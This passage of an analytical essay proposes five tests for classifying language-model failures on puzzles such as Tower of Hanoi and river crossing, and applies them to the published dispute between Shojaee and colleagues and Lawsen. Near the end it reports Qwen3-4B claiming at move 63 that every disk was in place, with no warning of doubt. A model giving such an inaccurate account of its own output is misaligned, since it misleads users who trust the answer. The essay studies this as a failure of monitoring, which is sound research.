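| 1. Was there a determinable right answer? | No | Faulty question |
| 2. Could the model express it under the test's conditions? | No | Interface limit |
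| 3. Does success return when only the form changes? | Yes | Performance error tied to the form |
| 4. Does the strategy work for the right reason in its training domain? | Yes | Misapplication of a sound strategy |
| | No | Shortcut, and possibly a defect |
| 5. Did the model signal doubt? | No | Failure of monitoring, in addition to any class above |

The test for whether a problem has a right answer comes first because a model cannot answer wrongly if no right answer exists. "This is impossible" can be a right answer if the marking allows for it. The second test covers length limits, compulsory formats and harnesses that discard a model's earlier work.

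In the third test, the new form of the problem must be as hard as the old one, so a request for a program cannot replace a long calculation. A critic may still regard dependence on the form as a limitation, as with people who can solve the medical problem only when it is stated in frequencies.

The fourth test uses familiar problems, which researchers often skip because the model gets them right. Researchers can check the model's steps as well as its answers, or change a feature that should not matter. The Covid detector that relied on the space above patients' shoulders would have failed this test before it reached a new hospital. The fifth test is used alongside the other classes, since a model can misapply a sound strategy with or without a warning.

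Applied to the dispute, the tests separate cases that both sides tended to discuss together.

| Case | Deciding test | Class |
|---|---|---|
| River crossing, six or more pairs, boat for three | 1 | Faulty question |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | 2 | Interface limit |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 to 10 disks | 4 | Undecided between misapplication and shortcut |
| River crossing, three pairs, boat for two | 3 | Undecided |

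Lawsen is right about the first two rows. On the third, the evidence favours Shojaee and colleagues' view that the models did fail, because the answer fitted within the limit and the models still failed when they were given the method or asked for fewer moves at a time. This evidence does not establish Shojaee and colleagues' wider conclusion about reasoning that generalises. A person who fully understands the puzzle might also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without pegs and disks to look at, and the study did not compare the models with people working under the same conditions.

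To decide the third row, researchers could give the models small puzzles that start with the disks scattered over the pegs in unusual positions. A model that had memorised the standard solutions would do much worse on these, while one that worked out each move would do about as well as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro did continue from the middle of small puzzles, but those positions were all on the standard route, so a memorised list could still have helped. For the last row, researchers would have to reword the three-pair crossing for the original models, keeping the rules and the number of moves the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved small crossings, but this does not explain why the other models failed. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might pass both tests.

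The models do less well on the fifth test. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the drop in reasoning on the hardest puzzles as a sign that the model implicitly recognised the task was beyond it. Even if they are right, the drop does not warn a user who sees only the final list of moves. If a model writes that it is stopping to save space, the user learns that the list is incomplete, but not that some of the moves on it may be illegal. Qwen3-4B gave neither warning when it reported at move 63 that every disk was in place.
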